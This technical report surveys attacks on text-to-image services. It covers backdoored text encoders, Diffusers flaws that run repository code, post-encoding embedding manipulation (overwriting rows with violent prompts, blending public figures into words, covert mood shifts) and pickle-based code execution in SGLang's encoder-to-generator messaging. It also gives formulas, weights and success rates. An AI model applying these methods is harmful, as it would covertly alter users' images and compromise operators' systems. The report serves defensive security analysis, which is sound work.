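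On platforms where customers upload their own combinations of models, the operator may not choose the encoder. A tampered encoder normally harms only the pictures of the customer who uploaded it. It can also harm other people's pictures if the platform reuses it for other customers, or if the customer runs a public app on top of it.

A backdoored weights file contains only numbers, so a scanner that looks for malicious code will find none. Some model repositories also contain program code, which gives an attacker another means of attack.

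### Loaders that run repository code

Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library for running image models, can load a whole pipeline with one command that names a repository on the Hugging Face Hub. Some pipelines need their own code, which the library is supposed to run only if the user turns on trust_remote_code, a setting that is off by default. Version 0.38.0 fixed three flaws that let a repository's code run with the setting off. GitHub published advisories on two of them on 7 May 2026.

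OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), a copy of GitHub's advisory in an open vulnerability database, covers CVE-2026-44513 and rates it 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The safety check was in the function that downloads a repository instead of at the point where the library loads code. This left three gaps:

- If a user took a model from one repository and pipeline code from another, the library checked the first repository's files and ran the second's code.
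- If the model was already on disk and the pipeline code came from the Hub, the library skipped the check.
- If a copy on disk included custom code for one of its components, the library ran that code without checking either.

Some operators download a model first so that they can inspect it before use. For them, two of the three gaps applied.

An attacker could exploit the second flaw, CVE-2026-44827, without the user doing anything unusual. According to GCVE's *GHSA-J7W6-VPVQ-J3GM* (2026), which carries GitHub's advisory, when the user had not asked for a custom pipeline, the library converted the empty setting into text and looked for a code file with that name. If an attacker had put such a file in the repository, the library could run it during a standard load. The configuration file still named a standard pipeline, and the load returned a working one, so the user would get pictures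 as usual.

The third, CVE-2026-45804, depended on timing. The library contacted the Hub twice, first to read and check the configuration, then to download the files. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) explains that an attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could get unchecked code onto the user's machine. The gap lasted about half a second in local tests. The attacker could not time the change for a particular victim, but could change a popular repository repeatedly and occasionally affect a download.

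By a rough calculation, if a repository had 10,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, a single change would catch someone only about 6% of the time. People who arrived just after the change would see the library's normal warning about custom code, which could expose the attempt. The attack failed against anyone who had pinned the download to a specific version or already had the files.

Version 0.38.0 moved the check to a function that handles all repository code, wherever it comes from. Operators who had upgraded in May were already protected when the advisory on the timing flaw appeared in July. Version 0.41.0, released in October, also made the library pin a repository to one version at the start of a load.

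OSV's *CVE-2026-65920* (2026) describes a later loading flaw, in Diffusers versions up to 0.39.0, that let a malicious model index read files elsewhere on the machine. It did not run code, and OSV lists its severity as medium. On 27 October 2026 Hugging Face released version 0.42.1 to close another way around trust_remote_code. A pipeline's configuration identifies each component, including the text encoder, by the names of a software library and a class within it. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) explains that the update changes how Diffusers interprets the library name in three loading paths. In the release notes, Hugging Face urged everyone on version 0.42.0, released four days earlier, to upgrade.

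An attacker can do more with code that runs during loading than with a backdoored encoder. The code can alter the encoder in memory after the operator has verified the file on disk, and it can read the prompts and passwords that the process handles. Upgrading Diffusers stops the known ways of running such code, but it does not protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves, which the newest version will still load.

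### Demonstrations and known incidents

No public report identifies a backdoored text encoder in a live text-to-image service. Struppek, Li, Chen and their colleagues showed that such attacks work on Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 by tampering with open models and testing them on their own machines.

The closest known case is a toxic-comment classifier on Hugging Face, which has no part in image generation. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zeng and others that examined language models with a backdoor detector called CLIBE. The detector flagged the classifier, which had more than 33,000 downloads in a month, as highly likely to contain a backdoor. This finding does not confirm an attack.

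The loading flaws have a similar record. The advisories on CVE-2026-44827 and CVE-2026-45804 include working demonstrations. The security company Action1, in *CVE-2026-44513*, reports no verified public exploitation of the first flaw. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), a vulnerability tracker's page with data from 27 November, lists no evidence of attacks that used the timing flaw and gives a 0.3% chance of exploitation within 30 days.

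The lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence of safety for encoders than for most software. A backdoor with a rare trigger causes no complaints until someone uses the trigger, and one that favours a brand may cause none even then. Li and colleagues counted downloads of the popular encoders on Civitai but reported no tests of those files for backdoors. Outsiders cannot inspect the encoders inside closed commercial services.

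## Changing the embedding after the prompt is encoded

Embedding manipulation changes the prompt embedding, the table of numbers that the text encoder passes to the image generator, after the encoder has produced it. The prompt, the token numbers and the weights of both models stay the same, so an operator who compares the encoder's file with the original will find no difference. A few extra lines of pipeline code are enough to make the change, and an intruder on the link between the encoder and the generator may not need to alter the code.

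Researchers have published several ways to change the embedding after the prompt is encoded. The crudest overwrites part of it with the embedding of a violent prompt. A more selective method mixes a famous person into the embedding of a single word. The most discreet nudges the embedding of every prompt towards a mood without changing the picture's subject.

### Overwriting rows with another prompt

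Jiang, Hou and colleagues, in *Embedding Based Sensitive Element Injection against Text-to-Image Generative Models*, start by encoding a violent prompt in advance with the service's own text encoder. When a user's prompt arrives, the attacker copies the first m rows of the violent embedding over the first m rows of the user's. If the user's embedding is

E = (e₁, e₂, …, e_n)

and the violent one consists of rows e′, the generator receives

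E_poisoned = (e′₁, …, e′_m, e_m₊₁, …, e_n)

The paper calls the replaced share the manipulating rate:

γ = m / n

At γ = 0 the user's embedding is intact, and at γ = 1 nothing of it remains. The attack involves no training.

The team tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three harmless prompts and three violent elements. To detect these elements in the generated pictures, they trained their own classifier, based on the 2014 image network VGG16, on pictures they had collected. The attack success rates were as follows.

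| User's prompt | Blood injected | Gun injected | Knife injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy flying a kite at sunset | 90% | 83% | 74% |
| Lady admiring cherry blossom | 92% | 88% | 79% |
| Friends skiing | 94% | 92% | 76% |

The abstract gives a success rate of 95%, but none of the nine entries reaches that figure, and their average is 85%. The paper also omits information needed to trust either number: how many pictures were used for each entry, how accurate the classifier is, and how often it finds blood or weapons in pictures from the untouched prompts. With 50 pictures per entry, chance alone could move a rate of 85% by about ten points in either direction. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless picture in five, a true rate of 68% would appear as 74%. The attack clearly puts violent content into many pictures, but the experiment is too small and described in too little detail to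 support a precise rate.

The success rate also does not show whether the user's own scene survived. For blood and guns, the attack worked best at γ = 0.5. The paper defines n only as the number of components in the user's embedding. If that means all 77 rows, γ = 0.5 replaces the first 38. The kite prompt fills only 16 rows, including its start and end markers, so the attacker would overwrite every word the user typed and leave only padding from the user's embedding.

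That padding may carry very little. *Padding Tone* (2025) replaced either the prompt rows or the padding rows of embeddings with neutral ones and generated 5,000 pictures for each combination. In Stable Diffusion 2, replacing the padding left the pictures practically unchanged, while keeping only the original padding produced pictures that had little to do with the prompt. The paper did not test version 1.4, but that version also uses a frozen CLIP encoder. At γ = 0.5, the method may therefore amount to swapping one prompt for another, and a user who asked for a boy with a kite would notice. If n counts only the words and markers of the prompt, half of them is eight rows, and more of the beach could remain.

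### Blending one word with a public figure

Roh, Yuan and Mao (2024), in *FAMEBIAS*, alter a single word and leave the other rows alone. The attacker chooses an occupation as the trigger, such as "chef", and a public figure as the target. Whenever a prompt contains the trigger, the attacker's code replaces its vector e_t with a weighted sum of that vector and the public figure's vector e_p:

e_r = α · e_p + β · e_t

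with α = 1.5 and β = 0.3. The intended picture shows the politician working as a chef, so that the user still gets a chef and has less reason to suspect tampering. The attacker needs access to an unmodified encoder to obtain e_p, but does not train anything.

The effect of these weights is easiest to see in two dimensions. Let the figure be e_p = (1, 0) and the occupation e_t = (0, 1), two perpendicular vectors of length 1. The blend is

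e_r = 1.5 · (1, 0) + 0.3 · (0, 1) = (1.5, 0.3)

The blend's length is √(1.5² + 0.3²) = √2.34, or about 1.53. Its cosine similarity is 1.5 / 1.53 = 0.98 to the public figure and 0.3 / 1.53 = 0.20 to the occupation. The blend points in almost the same direction as the figure's embedding and is about 1.5 times as long as either original. With both weights at 0.5, it would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each original and a length of 0.71.

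Real embeddings of a name and an occupation are unlikely to be perpendicular. If the cosine between them were 0.5, the blend would have a cosine of 0.99 to the figure and 0.63 to the occupation, and its length would be 1.67. The blend would be closer to the chef embedding than in the perpendicular case, but only because the two original vectors already overlapped.

In cross-attention, each row's key and value are the row multiplied by fixed matrices, so a row 1.5 times as long has a score and a value 1.5 times as large. Suppose the figure's row would originally score 4 in the region where a face is forming, and each of the other 76 rows would score 0. Softmax would give the figure's row e⁴ / (e⁴ + 76), or 42%, of the region's attention. Making the row 1.5 times as long would raise its score to 6 and its share of the attention to 84%.

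The occupation can still appear in the picture despite its small weight, because the encoder has already mixed information about "chef" into the rows that follow it. The attacker does not change those rows.

Roh and his co-authors tested Stable Diffusion 2 with eight public figures and ten occupations. They used three phrasings ("photo of a", "portrait of a" and "image of a") and generated four pictures for each combination, 960 in all. They then used LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, to check whether the person looked like the public figure and like a member of the occupation. It recognised the figure in 53% of pictures and the occupation in 65%.

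These may not be the same pictures, so the share that showed both could be anywhere from 18% to 53%. When the attack paired "doctor" with Narendra Modi, LLaVA recognised Modi in all 12 pictures and a doctor in none, so the attack had replaced the user's subject instead of blending Modi with it.

Averages over the ten occupations and three phrasings differ enormously from one figure to the next.

| Public figure | Figure recognised | Occupation recognised |
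|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 88% | 52% |
| Fidel Castro | 70% | 69% |
| Narendra Modi | 69% | 48% |
| Donald Trump | 67% | 67% |
| Michelle Obama | 60% | 70% |
| Angela Merkel | 49% | 62% |
| Kamala Harris | 14% | 74% |
| Shakira | 3% | 80% |

The four men average 74% and the four women 32%. Roh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Men dominate the chosen occupations, so the model's stereotypes may work against a female target, and people who appear in fewer training pictures are harder to inject. To test the first idea, they added a second shift, from "men" to "women", to the blend of "doctor" and Shakira. The nine resulting pictures consistently had the right face shape and mostly the right hair.

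People who looked at those nine pictures recognised Shakira, but LLaVA labelled all nine "no", so her 3% is partly due to LLaVA's errors. The team also had three people label 320 pictures and measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the public figures, the people agreed with one another at 0.73, and LLaVA agreed with their majority at 0.76. On the occupations, the values were 0.58 and 0.69. Overall, LLaVA was thus as good as another human rater. On Castro and Shakira it did much worse, at times worse than guessing, so Castro's 70% is as unreliable as Shakira's 3%.

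The results are somewhat optimistic because Roh and his co-authors tuned the weights on the same pairs they later reported. They reran the experiment with different values and picked 1.5 and 0.3, which gave the highest product of the two recognition rates. The same weights might do worse on a new pair. However, an attacker targeting one politician can tune the weights for that person alone.

The trigger word does not have to name the person in the picture. In prompts such as "a photo of a doctor holding a stethoscope", the team blended the figure into the embedding of the word for the tool, here "stethoscope". LLaVA recognised the figure in 36% of these pictures, compared with 46% for the ordinary "photo of a" prompts.

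### Erasing the public figure as a defence

Roh and colleagues knew of no defence designed for this kind of attack, so they tried Unified Concept Editing, which was built for another purpose. It changes the image generator's weights, without retraining, so that the generator can no longer draw a chosen person, object or style. They used it to erase the targeted figures from Stable Diffusion 2, then reran the attack with the "photo of a" prompts.

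| | Figure recognised | Occupation recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 46% | 73% |
| After erasure | 0% | 8.75% |

The public figure disappeared from the pictures, along with nearly everything else. Only 28 of 320 pictures still showed the occupation, and many contained just coloured patterns. The worked example suggests this happened because the blend points almost entirely at the public figure, so once the generator can no longer draw that figure, the altered row gives it little else to draw.

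Erasure thus makes a covert attack obvious, which helps because users are more likely to complain about coloured patterns than about a familiar-looking chef. But the attacker's code is still in place and can switch to someone the operator has not erased. The operator also has to know the target in advance, and customers can no longer get legitimate portraits of that person. Each further erasure reduces the generator's general ability, so erasing a long list of likely targets is not a good solution either. An operator who discovers the attack would do better to find and remove the code that alters the embedding.

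### Pushing every prompt in one direction

Blending inserts a particular vector for a particular word. Other methods add a direction, meaning the difference between two kinds of prompt, which the attacker can apply in any strength. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating and Mitigating Generative Model Biases without Retraining*, collected captions that contain "dog" and captions that contain "cat", encoded them and averaged each group. With c_A as the average for dogs and c_B as the average for cats, they change a user's embedding X to

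X′ = X + S · (c_B − c_A)

S sets the severity of the shift. At 0 the picture doesn't change, larger values move it further towards a cat, and negative values move it away. The team tried values from −3 to 3 on Stable Diffusion. They also tied the shift to triggers with no meaning of their own and reported attack success rates of up to 100%. They used the same arithmetic for a benign purpose as well, to even out gender, age and race in pictures of people.

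A cat in place of a dog is easy to see. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, looked for a direction that would change the mood of a picture and little besides. They had GPT-4 write 200 neutral captions about people in everyday scenes and then rewrite each one by adding gloomy adjectives. Friends having a picnic in a park became unruly friends having a chaotic picnic in an untidy park. With v_i^neutral and v_i^negative as the embeddings of the two versions of caption i, the direction is the average difference:

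v_diff = (1/N) · Σ (v_i^negative − v_i^neutral)

Averaging largely cancels out details specific to one pair, such as picnics, and leaves the gloom that all the pairs share. Restricting the edits to adjectives helps, because when GPT-4 could rewrite the captions freely, changes in sentence structure also entered the average and distorted the pictures.

Added at full strength to every prompt, this direction did too much to some pictures and too little to others. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a small network to scale it. The network reads the user's embedding and produces one factor for each of the 77 rows and one for each of the 1,024 columns. If s(v_user) stands for the resulting table of factors, the generator receives

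v_biased = v_user + s(v_user) ⊙ v_diff

where ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. If the direction would move two entries by 0.4 and −0.2, and their factors are 0.5 and 1, the entries move by 0.2 and −0.2. The team trained the network on the same 200 pairs, so that the scaled direction would come as close as possible to each pair's own difference. The encoder and the image generator need no training.

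For the main test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, they took 1,000 captions about people and generated two pictures from each, with and without the attack, using the same starting noise. They used LLaVA to classify the attacked picture as more negative, more positive or similar in mood compared with the unattacked one. They also used CLIP to measure how well the attacked picture matched the user's prompt and how much it resembled the unattacked picture.

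| Change made | Second picture more negative | Match with the prompt | Similarity to the unattacked picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.3633 | 1.0000 |
| Negative adjectives added to the prompt | 89.1% | 0.3458 | 0.7354 |
| Direction at full strength | 82.2% | 0.3596 | 0.8143 |
| Direction scaled by the network | 80.2% | 0.3637 | 0.8793 |

Rewriting the prompt had the strongest effect on mood, but it also changed the picture most. The scaling network's success rate was two points lower, but it kept the picture closer to what the user would have received. Typical changes are a frown in place of a calm expression, a tenser posture or a darker wall behind the subject. A direction towards cheerfulness worked about as well, making 83.7% of pictures more positive.

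Huang and colleagues also ran Vice's method as a baseline for the negative mood. It made 59.0% of pictures more negative but 40.8% of them more positive. A direction taken from one attribute evidently captures a mood less well than one taken from 200 varied rewrites.

The attack needs little training data and still works when some of that data is wrong. It succeeded 63% of the time with only 50 pairs of captions, and 72.2% of the time with errors in a tenth of the rewrites. Although the network was trained only on captions about people, LLaVA rated 95.1% of animal pictures and 89.2% of landscapes and street scenes as more negative. Some of the changes were obvious, such as one that put a bus travelling through the mountains on a tow truck.

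### How far to trust the mood results

Huang and colleagues obtained the 14.4% in the first row of the table by giving LLaVA two copies of the same picture, so it measures how often LLaVA wrongly reports a worse mood. Errors of that size cannot explain a rise to 80.2%.

LLaVA's errors on identical pictures matter more for SDXL. It rated the second of two identical pictures more positive in 46.9% of cases, which shows only that it is unreliable on such pairs. The paper takes this as evidence that SDXL draws cheerful pictures by default, but a comparison of identical pictures can't show that. Under the negative attack, LLaVA rated 35.1% of SDXL's pictures of people more negative, up from 1.7%, and 33.4% more positive. The attack shifted the mood in the intended direction, though far less dependably than on Stable Diffusion 2.1. On animals and landscapes, its success rate again exceeded 90%.

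Human judgements support the main finding. Huang and colleagues showed 24 participants 20 pairs of pictures each, with one attacked and one normal picture per pair, and first asked which was more likely to contain an implanted bias. Participants chose the attacked picture 35.8% of the time and the normal one 35.7%, and were otherwise unsure. When the researchers put the bias into the prompt's wording instead, participants chose the altered picture 57.5% of the time. The researchers then asked which picture was more negative, and participants chose the attacked one 67.3% of the time and the normal one 8.9%.

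So the participants could feel the difference in mood but could not tell which picture had been altered, even though they saw both and knew that one might be biased. A customer sees only one picture and has no such warning. The study did not test whether a long series of slightly gloomy pictures would change anyone's opinions, as Huang and colleagues fear.

Two existing methods for removing bias hardly reduced the attack's success rate, which was 80.2% without them. Subtracting the directions of particular biased words from the embedding lowered it to 78.2%. Altering the end marker's row lowered it to 79.6% but ruined the images, and the prompt match fell to 0.139. Both methods target biases attached to single words, such as the gender a model assumes for an occupation, whereas the mood direction spreads over the whole sentence.

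### Access, preparation and what filters can see

All these methods require write access to the embedding. They differ in what else the attacker has to read and prepare, and in what a customer might notice.

| Method | What the attacker reads | Preparation | What the customer may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting rows | Nothing | Encoding one violent prompt | Blood or a weapon, possibly an entirely different scene |
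| Blending a word (FameBias) | Which row holds the trigger word | Encoding one name and choosing two weights | A familiar face, sometimes without the requested occupation |
| Adding a scaled direction | The user's embedding | 200 pairs of captions and a small trained network | A slightly different mood |

The least visible result takes the most preparation, but none of the work is hard. Of the three methods, only blending requires locating a word in the prompt, so code that sees only the finished embedding would first have to work out where the trigger is. The averaged direction affects every prompt unless whoever runs the code applies it only to certain customers.

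Prompt filters miss all three because they examine only the text, which is harmless. A filter is right to approve "a boy is flying a kite on a beach". The violent content is added later, as numbers in the embedding that correspond to no sentence, so using a better language model as the filter would not help.

Filters on the finished picture do better against crude changes. One that looks for blood or weapons may stop the overwriting attack. Filters would not catch a politician in a chef's hat unless the service forbids pictures of real people, and no service forbids a tired expression. An operator could also check whether each picture matches its prompt. This might flag many FameBias pictures, since about a third of them did not show the requested occupation. It would not catch the mood attack, under which the average match score rose from 0.3633 to 0.3637. To catch that attack reliably,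 the operator has to examine the embedding before the generator uses it.

### Do the attacks carry over to newer encoders?

Most of this evidence comes from old models with small CLIP encoders. Jiang, Hou and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Roh and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 2. Chen and colleagues found that research on encoder backdoors also concentrates on early models.

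Huang and colleagues also repeated the negative attack on Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1-schnell and MUSE, an image model that does not use diffusion. On MUSE, the share of pictures that were more negative rose from 10.8% to 91.2%. On FLUX.1-schnell, it rose from 8.0% to 65.4%, but the share that were more positive also rose, from 21.2% to 34.4%. The attack therefore changed the mood of nearly every FLUX picture, but shifted about a third of them toward the positive.

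None of the three attack papers tested a general-purpose language model as the encoder, which is what FLUX.2 uses. The nearest evidence is mixed. It comes from research on image editing, where people shift embeddings for their own purposes, and from one study of safety measures.

Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, give reason to doubt that the attacks transfer. They averaged the differences between 50 pairs of prompts to get the direction of one forbidden concept, then looked up the words closest to it. The closest words in CLIP's vocabulary all described the concept, but those in the vocabulary of T5, the larger encoder in FLUX.1, were unrelated, such as "matter" and "taking". The researchers concluded that T5 represents whole sentences more than single words, and that attacks relying on word-level similarity therefore tend to fail on FLUX.

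But those attacks use the direction to find a new prompt, so they have to turn it back into words. An intermediary with write access can skip that step and add the direction straight to the embedding. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) did this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* to edit images, for example to make a person smile more or a scene look wintry. They built each direction from 100 contrasting prompts and used it on FLUX.1-dev and on Qwen-Image-Edit, which encodes its instructions with a multimodal language model. On their measure of how much the image gained the wanted attribute, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.38 and Qwen-Image-Edit 0.63. A simple averaged direction can therefore work with this newer kind of encoder, at least when the user has asked for the edit.

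The result depended on which rows were shifted. When Ekin and Gandelsman shifted only the first token on FLUX.1-dev, the score fell to 0.15. Shifting every token raised it to 0.44 but disturbed the rest of the picture much more than shifting only the relevant words, which they had a language model pick out. A covert attacker would likewise have to either read the prompt to find the right words or accept side effects that a user might see. Averaging can also mix in unintended attributes. When most of the "old" people in the prompts were men, the direction for age also changed gender.

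In *Token-to-Token Alignment of Text Embeddings for Semantic Blending*, Huberman, Mokady and colleagues (2026) found that directly mixing two prompts' embeddings in FLUX.2 Klein, with its Qwen3 encoder, often gives incoherent pictures. If one prompt describes a man holding a ginger cat and another describes the same scene in the passive voice, the cat occupies different rows in the two embeddings, so mixing row by row combines the cat with something else. To prevent this, they used a language model to rewrite both prompts into a common structure, then matched the rows by cosine similarity. Plain mixing then produced smooth transitions.

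The finding is most serious for methods that combine the embeddings of two whole prompts. FameBias avoids much of the misalignment because it alters only the row of its trigger word. It may have a different problem, because a language model can spread the original word's meaning into later rows at each of its dozens of layers, and the blend doesn't change those rows. Nobody has measured the size of that effect in FLUX.2.

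Overwriting would also behave differently on newer models. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the image generator updates the text rows as it works. *Padding Tone* found that these models store and retrieve information in the padding rows during generation, even though the encoder put nothing useful there. A manipulating rate measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is therefore a poor guide to how many rows an attacker would need to replace in FLUX.

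Some newer generators take both the table and a pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole prompt. *SHIFT* (2026) uses pairs of prompts, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", to compute one direction for that vector and another for the text rows inside the generator. An operator who protects only the table would leave the pooled vector open to the same kind of shift.

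A single word's meaning can be changed on FLUX if the change comes earlier. In *Minimal, Local, and Robust*, He, Zhang and Zhao (2025) edit the vector that the encoder looks up for a word before it considers the context. They used this to stop models from assuming that a nurse is a woman. The edit changes 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4,864 in FLUX. The encoder then processes the altered word normally, so the new meaning reaches the other rows too. But the edit alters the encoder's weights, so a comparison with the original file would reveal it.

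A shifted embedding can only produce what the image generator is able to draw, whichever encoder is used. Ekin and Gandelsman could not steer a hand from five fingers to six, because the model drew five even when prompted for six. Roh and colleagues had to choose public figures whom Stable Diffusion 2 could draw clearly, and an attacker with a more capable generator would have more people to choose from.

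## The connection between the encoder and the image generator

How an attacker gets write access to an embedding depends on whether the encoder and the image generator share a process. If they run separately, the attacker may only need to control part of the route between them.

### When the embedding leaves the encoder's process

Most image software keeps the embedding in one process. A single program loads the encoder, the image generator, the decoder and any adapters, and an operator who needs more capacity starts another copy of the whole program. Yang and colleagues call this monolithic serving, and in April 2026 they classed Diffusers, ComfyUI, xDiT, SGLang-Diffusion and vLLM-Omni as monolithic.

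This wastes memory, because the image generator is usually the only part that needs a second copy. The full set of models is often 1.7 to 4 times as large as the generator alone. Yang's team built LegoDiffusion, which runs each model as a separate job on any free GPU in the cluster. In tests based on a production service's request records, it handled up to three times the request rate of the strongest alternative while finishing 90% of requests by their deadlines. The alternatives were all variants of Diffusers, so the result doesn't show how much an operator would gain over a faster monolithic system. Splitting the models added at most 150 milliseconds to jobs that typically take 2 to 20 seconds.

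Some models are too large for one GPU. In *DisagFusion*, Zha, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen-Image-2512 at 58.1 GB, which does not fit on a 40 GB data-centre card. They ran the encoder, generator and decoder as separate services, each permanently loaded on its own GPUs. Across their tests, this setup handled 3.4 to 20.5 times as many requests as a single program that kept loading and unloading models.

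In one video test, encoding took about 5 seconds and generation 74, so the best division of eight GPUs was one encoder, six generators and one decoder. All six generators depend on the same encoder. LegoDiffusion has a similar effect because it batches requests from different workflows that use the same encoder. An attacker who controls a shared encoder, or its outgoing connection, can affect every customer whose requests pass through it.

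Some of the software that Yang and colleagues called monolithic also supports disaggregated serving. SGLang's documentation describes a mode with separate encoder, denoiser and decoder roles and a central server that routes requests between them. Single-server mode is the default, so an operator has to turn the disaggregated mode on. The encoder role prepares the starting latent as well as the embedding, so an attacker on its connection to the denoiser may be able to change both.

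*vLLM-Omni* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as "fully disaggregated", which seems to contradict Yang's classification because the two descriptions fit different models. When an image model combines a large language model with a diffusion model, vLLM-Omni gives each its own engine. Yang and colleagues note that for ordinary diffusion models, it reuses the pipeline design of Diffusers, which keeps the encoder and generator together.

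Dynamo, NVIDIA's serving software, can run vLLM-Omni's stages as independent processes on separate GPUs. NVIDIA's *vLLM-Omni Disaggregated Multi-Stage Serving* lists only one tested model, GLM-Image, and calls support for it experimental. LMSYS's *Full-Stack Performance Optimization of AR+DiT in SGL-Diffusion* (2026) explains that in GLM-Image, a language model first writes "semantic prior tokens", a plan of the picture, which a diffusion model then turns into an image. The first stage therefore passes on a list of token numbers instead of a conventional prompt embedding, and changing that list would change the plan for the picture.

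### What travels and who could change it

A FLUX.2 embedding is about a hundred times as large as the 158 kB one in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each of its 512 positions combines three layers' outputs of 5,120 numbers, which makes

512 × 3 × 5,120 = 7,864,320 numbers

or about 15.7 MB at two bytes per number. The receiver also needs a short description of the data, such as its shape, number type and request ID.

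LegoDiffusion sends the embedding and its description by different routes. The GPU that ran the encoder keeps the embedding in a local store. A coordinator sends the next GPU the description, which includes the embedding's memory address, and that GPU copies the embedding directly from the first GPU's memory. The coordinator sends its messages with ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs, and the GPU copies the embedding with NVSHMEM, NVIDIA's library for direct transfers between GPUs.

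An attacker could alter the embedding or the address that points to it. If the address for one customer's request pointed to another customer's embedding, the generator would create an image from the wrong prompt even though every embedding was intact.

Developers who add a model to LegoDiffusion must declare the type of each input, so the software can catch a wrongly connected component before the service runs. This check doesn't catch an altered embedding, which has the same type as the original. The system also treats intermediate data as immutable, meaning its own code never changes a tensor (a table of numbers) after creating it. That simplifies recovery from failures, but it doesn't prevent an intruder from changing the data in memory.

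vLLM-Omni uses shared memory for large transfers between stages on one machine. Between machines it can use Mooncake, a transfer library that works over ordinary TCP connections or RDMA, which lets one machine read or write another's memory directly. In a test with a speech model, moving data between two stages took 5.49 milliseconds through shared memory and 8.28 through Mooncake.

Dynamo's router passes references to the data between stages and never reads the data, so it cannot check an embedding. An operator who wants embeddings checked has to add the check to the stage that receives them.

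| Arrangement | What carries the embedding | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| One process | The program's own memory | Anyone who can run code in that process |
| Two processes on one machine | Shared memory | Any program with write permission for that memory |
| Two machines on an ordinary network | TCP messages | Anyone who controls the route, if the messages carry no authentication |
| Two GPUs with direct transfer | RDMA or NVSHMEM | Any process with write access to the shared GPU memory |
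| A remote encoder on the internet | An HTTPS response | The encoder's operator, or any software that handles the response after decryption |

### The remote encoder for FLUX.2

FLUX.2's text encoder has 24 billion parameters and needs about 48 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. Hugging Face offers software that sends the prompt to a remote encoder instead of running the encoder locally. If most of the image generator is also held in main memory, the user's graphics card needs only about 8 GB.

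The code for Hugging Face's public FLUX.2 demonstration sends the prompt and an access token over HTTPS to a remote encoder, which returns the embedding as a file. The code checks that the server reported success, opens the file with PyTorch's torch.load function and passes the result to the image generator. It does not compare the embedding with the prompt or check a signature on the embedding.

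HTTPS keeps outsiders from changing the encoder's response. It does not protect against whoever controls the encoder's server, or against a company proxy that decrypts employees' traffic. Either could return the embedding of a different prompt, and the generator would accept it. The encoder's operator also receives the text of every prompt.

The file format is a separate risk because torch.load can read files that contain Python objects, and in older versions of PyTorch a malicious file could run code by default. Since version 2.6, the default setting accepts only tensors and a short list of other types. The demonstration code does not specify the setting, so its safety here depends on the operator's version of PyTorch.

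### Messages that could run code in SGLang

Orca Security described two SGLang components that accepted dangerous messages from anyone who could reach them. Its researcher Igor Stepansky found the flaws in February 2026. The first flaw, CVE-2026-3059, was in a broker that takes batches of image requests from other programs. The broker started automatically with the image server, listened on every network interface of the machine, and required no password or key. SGLang had a setting for the broker's address, but the code ignored it.

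The SGLang process read incoming messages as pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out as it reads them. An attacker could include instructions to run a command, so a single message was enough to take over the process. Checking the request after reading it would not have helped, because the command would already have run.

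An attack is possible only if the operator has enabled image generation and the attacker knows the broker's port and can reach it, according to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. SGLang's default text-only servers were not at risk. Orca rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and knew of no attacks when it published its findings in March 2026.

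This broker carried image requests, not finished embeddings, but an attacker who takes over the serving process can alter those too.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-3060, was in the encoder parallel disaggregation system. LMSYS's *EPD Disaggregation* (2026) explains that this system separates vision encoding from language processing in models that answer questions about pictures. The encoders convert pictures that users upload and send the output to a language model, so the system does not carry prompt embeddings to an image generator. SGLang documents several ways to transfer the encoders' output, and Orca found the same unsafe use of pickle in one that relies on ZeroMQ. vLLM's separate encoder also handles vision. An operator who runs only text-to-image models would not normally use either system.

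### Fixing the connection

CERT/CC's note, last updated in April 2026, names SGLang 0.5.10 as the version that addresses both flaws and a third in a script for replaying crash records. The code change that the note cites, *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026), initially included a restricted pickle reader for all three, with lists of permitted and forbidden contents. The reader added less than a microsecond per message, but a reviewer pointed out a way around the lists. The author then limited the change to the crash script and left the two network flaws for later work. An operator who relies on the upgrade should therefore also check which addresses the broker listens on and whether it still accepts pickle.

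The developers discussed two stronger remedies. One was to use msgpack, a format that can hold numbers, text and lists but no instructions to run. It doesn't support tensors directly, so the developers would have to convert them. The other was to keep pickle and sign each message with a secret key, as NVIDIA's language-model server TensorRT-LLM does. TensorRT-LLM had its own deserialisation flaw in versions before 0.18.2 (GCVE, 2025).

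A connection between an encoder and a generator needs both signed messages and a data-only format. Without signatures, anyone who can reach the port can send a false message, even in a data-only format. Signatures shut out senders without the key, but an attacker who takes over a machine with the key can still send a pickle that runs code on the others. A data-only format prevents messages from running code this way.

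CERT/CC had suggested a transitional patch that made the broker listen only on its own machine and tried msgpack before pickle. Orca judged the first change effective against remote attacks. The second would not have been enough alone, because an attacker could send a message that msgpack could not read, which the software would then open as pickle.

CERT/CC recommends running such servers on a private network, which keeps out strangers. One SGLang reviewer thought the danger overstated because operators usually do this. However, a compromised machine on the same network can still reach the server, and software can expose a port without the operator realising.

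That happened with CVE-2026-7301, a similar flaw in the component that schedules SGLang's image requests. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (May 2026) reported that this component listened on all interfaces by default. Antiproof, which discovered the flaw, found that the default in the code was safe but that every serving example in SGLang's installation guide changed it to all interfaces, so an operator who followed the guide would have exposed the port.

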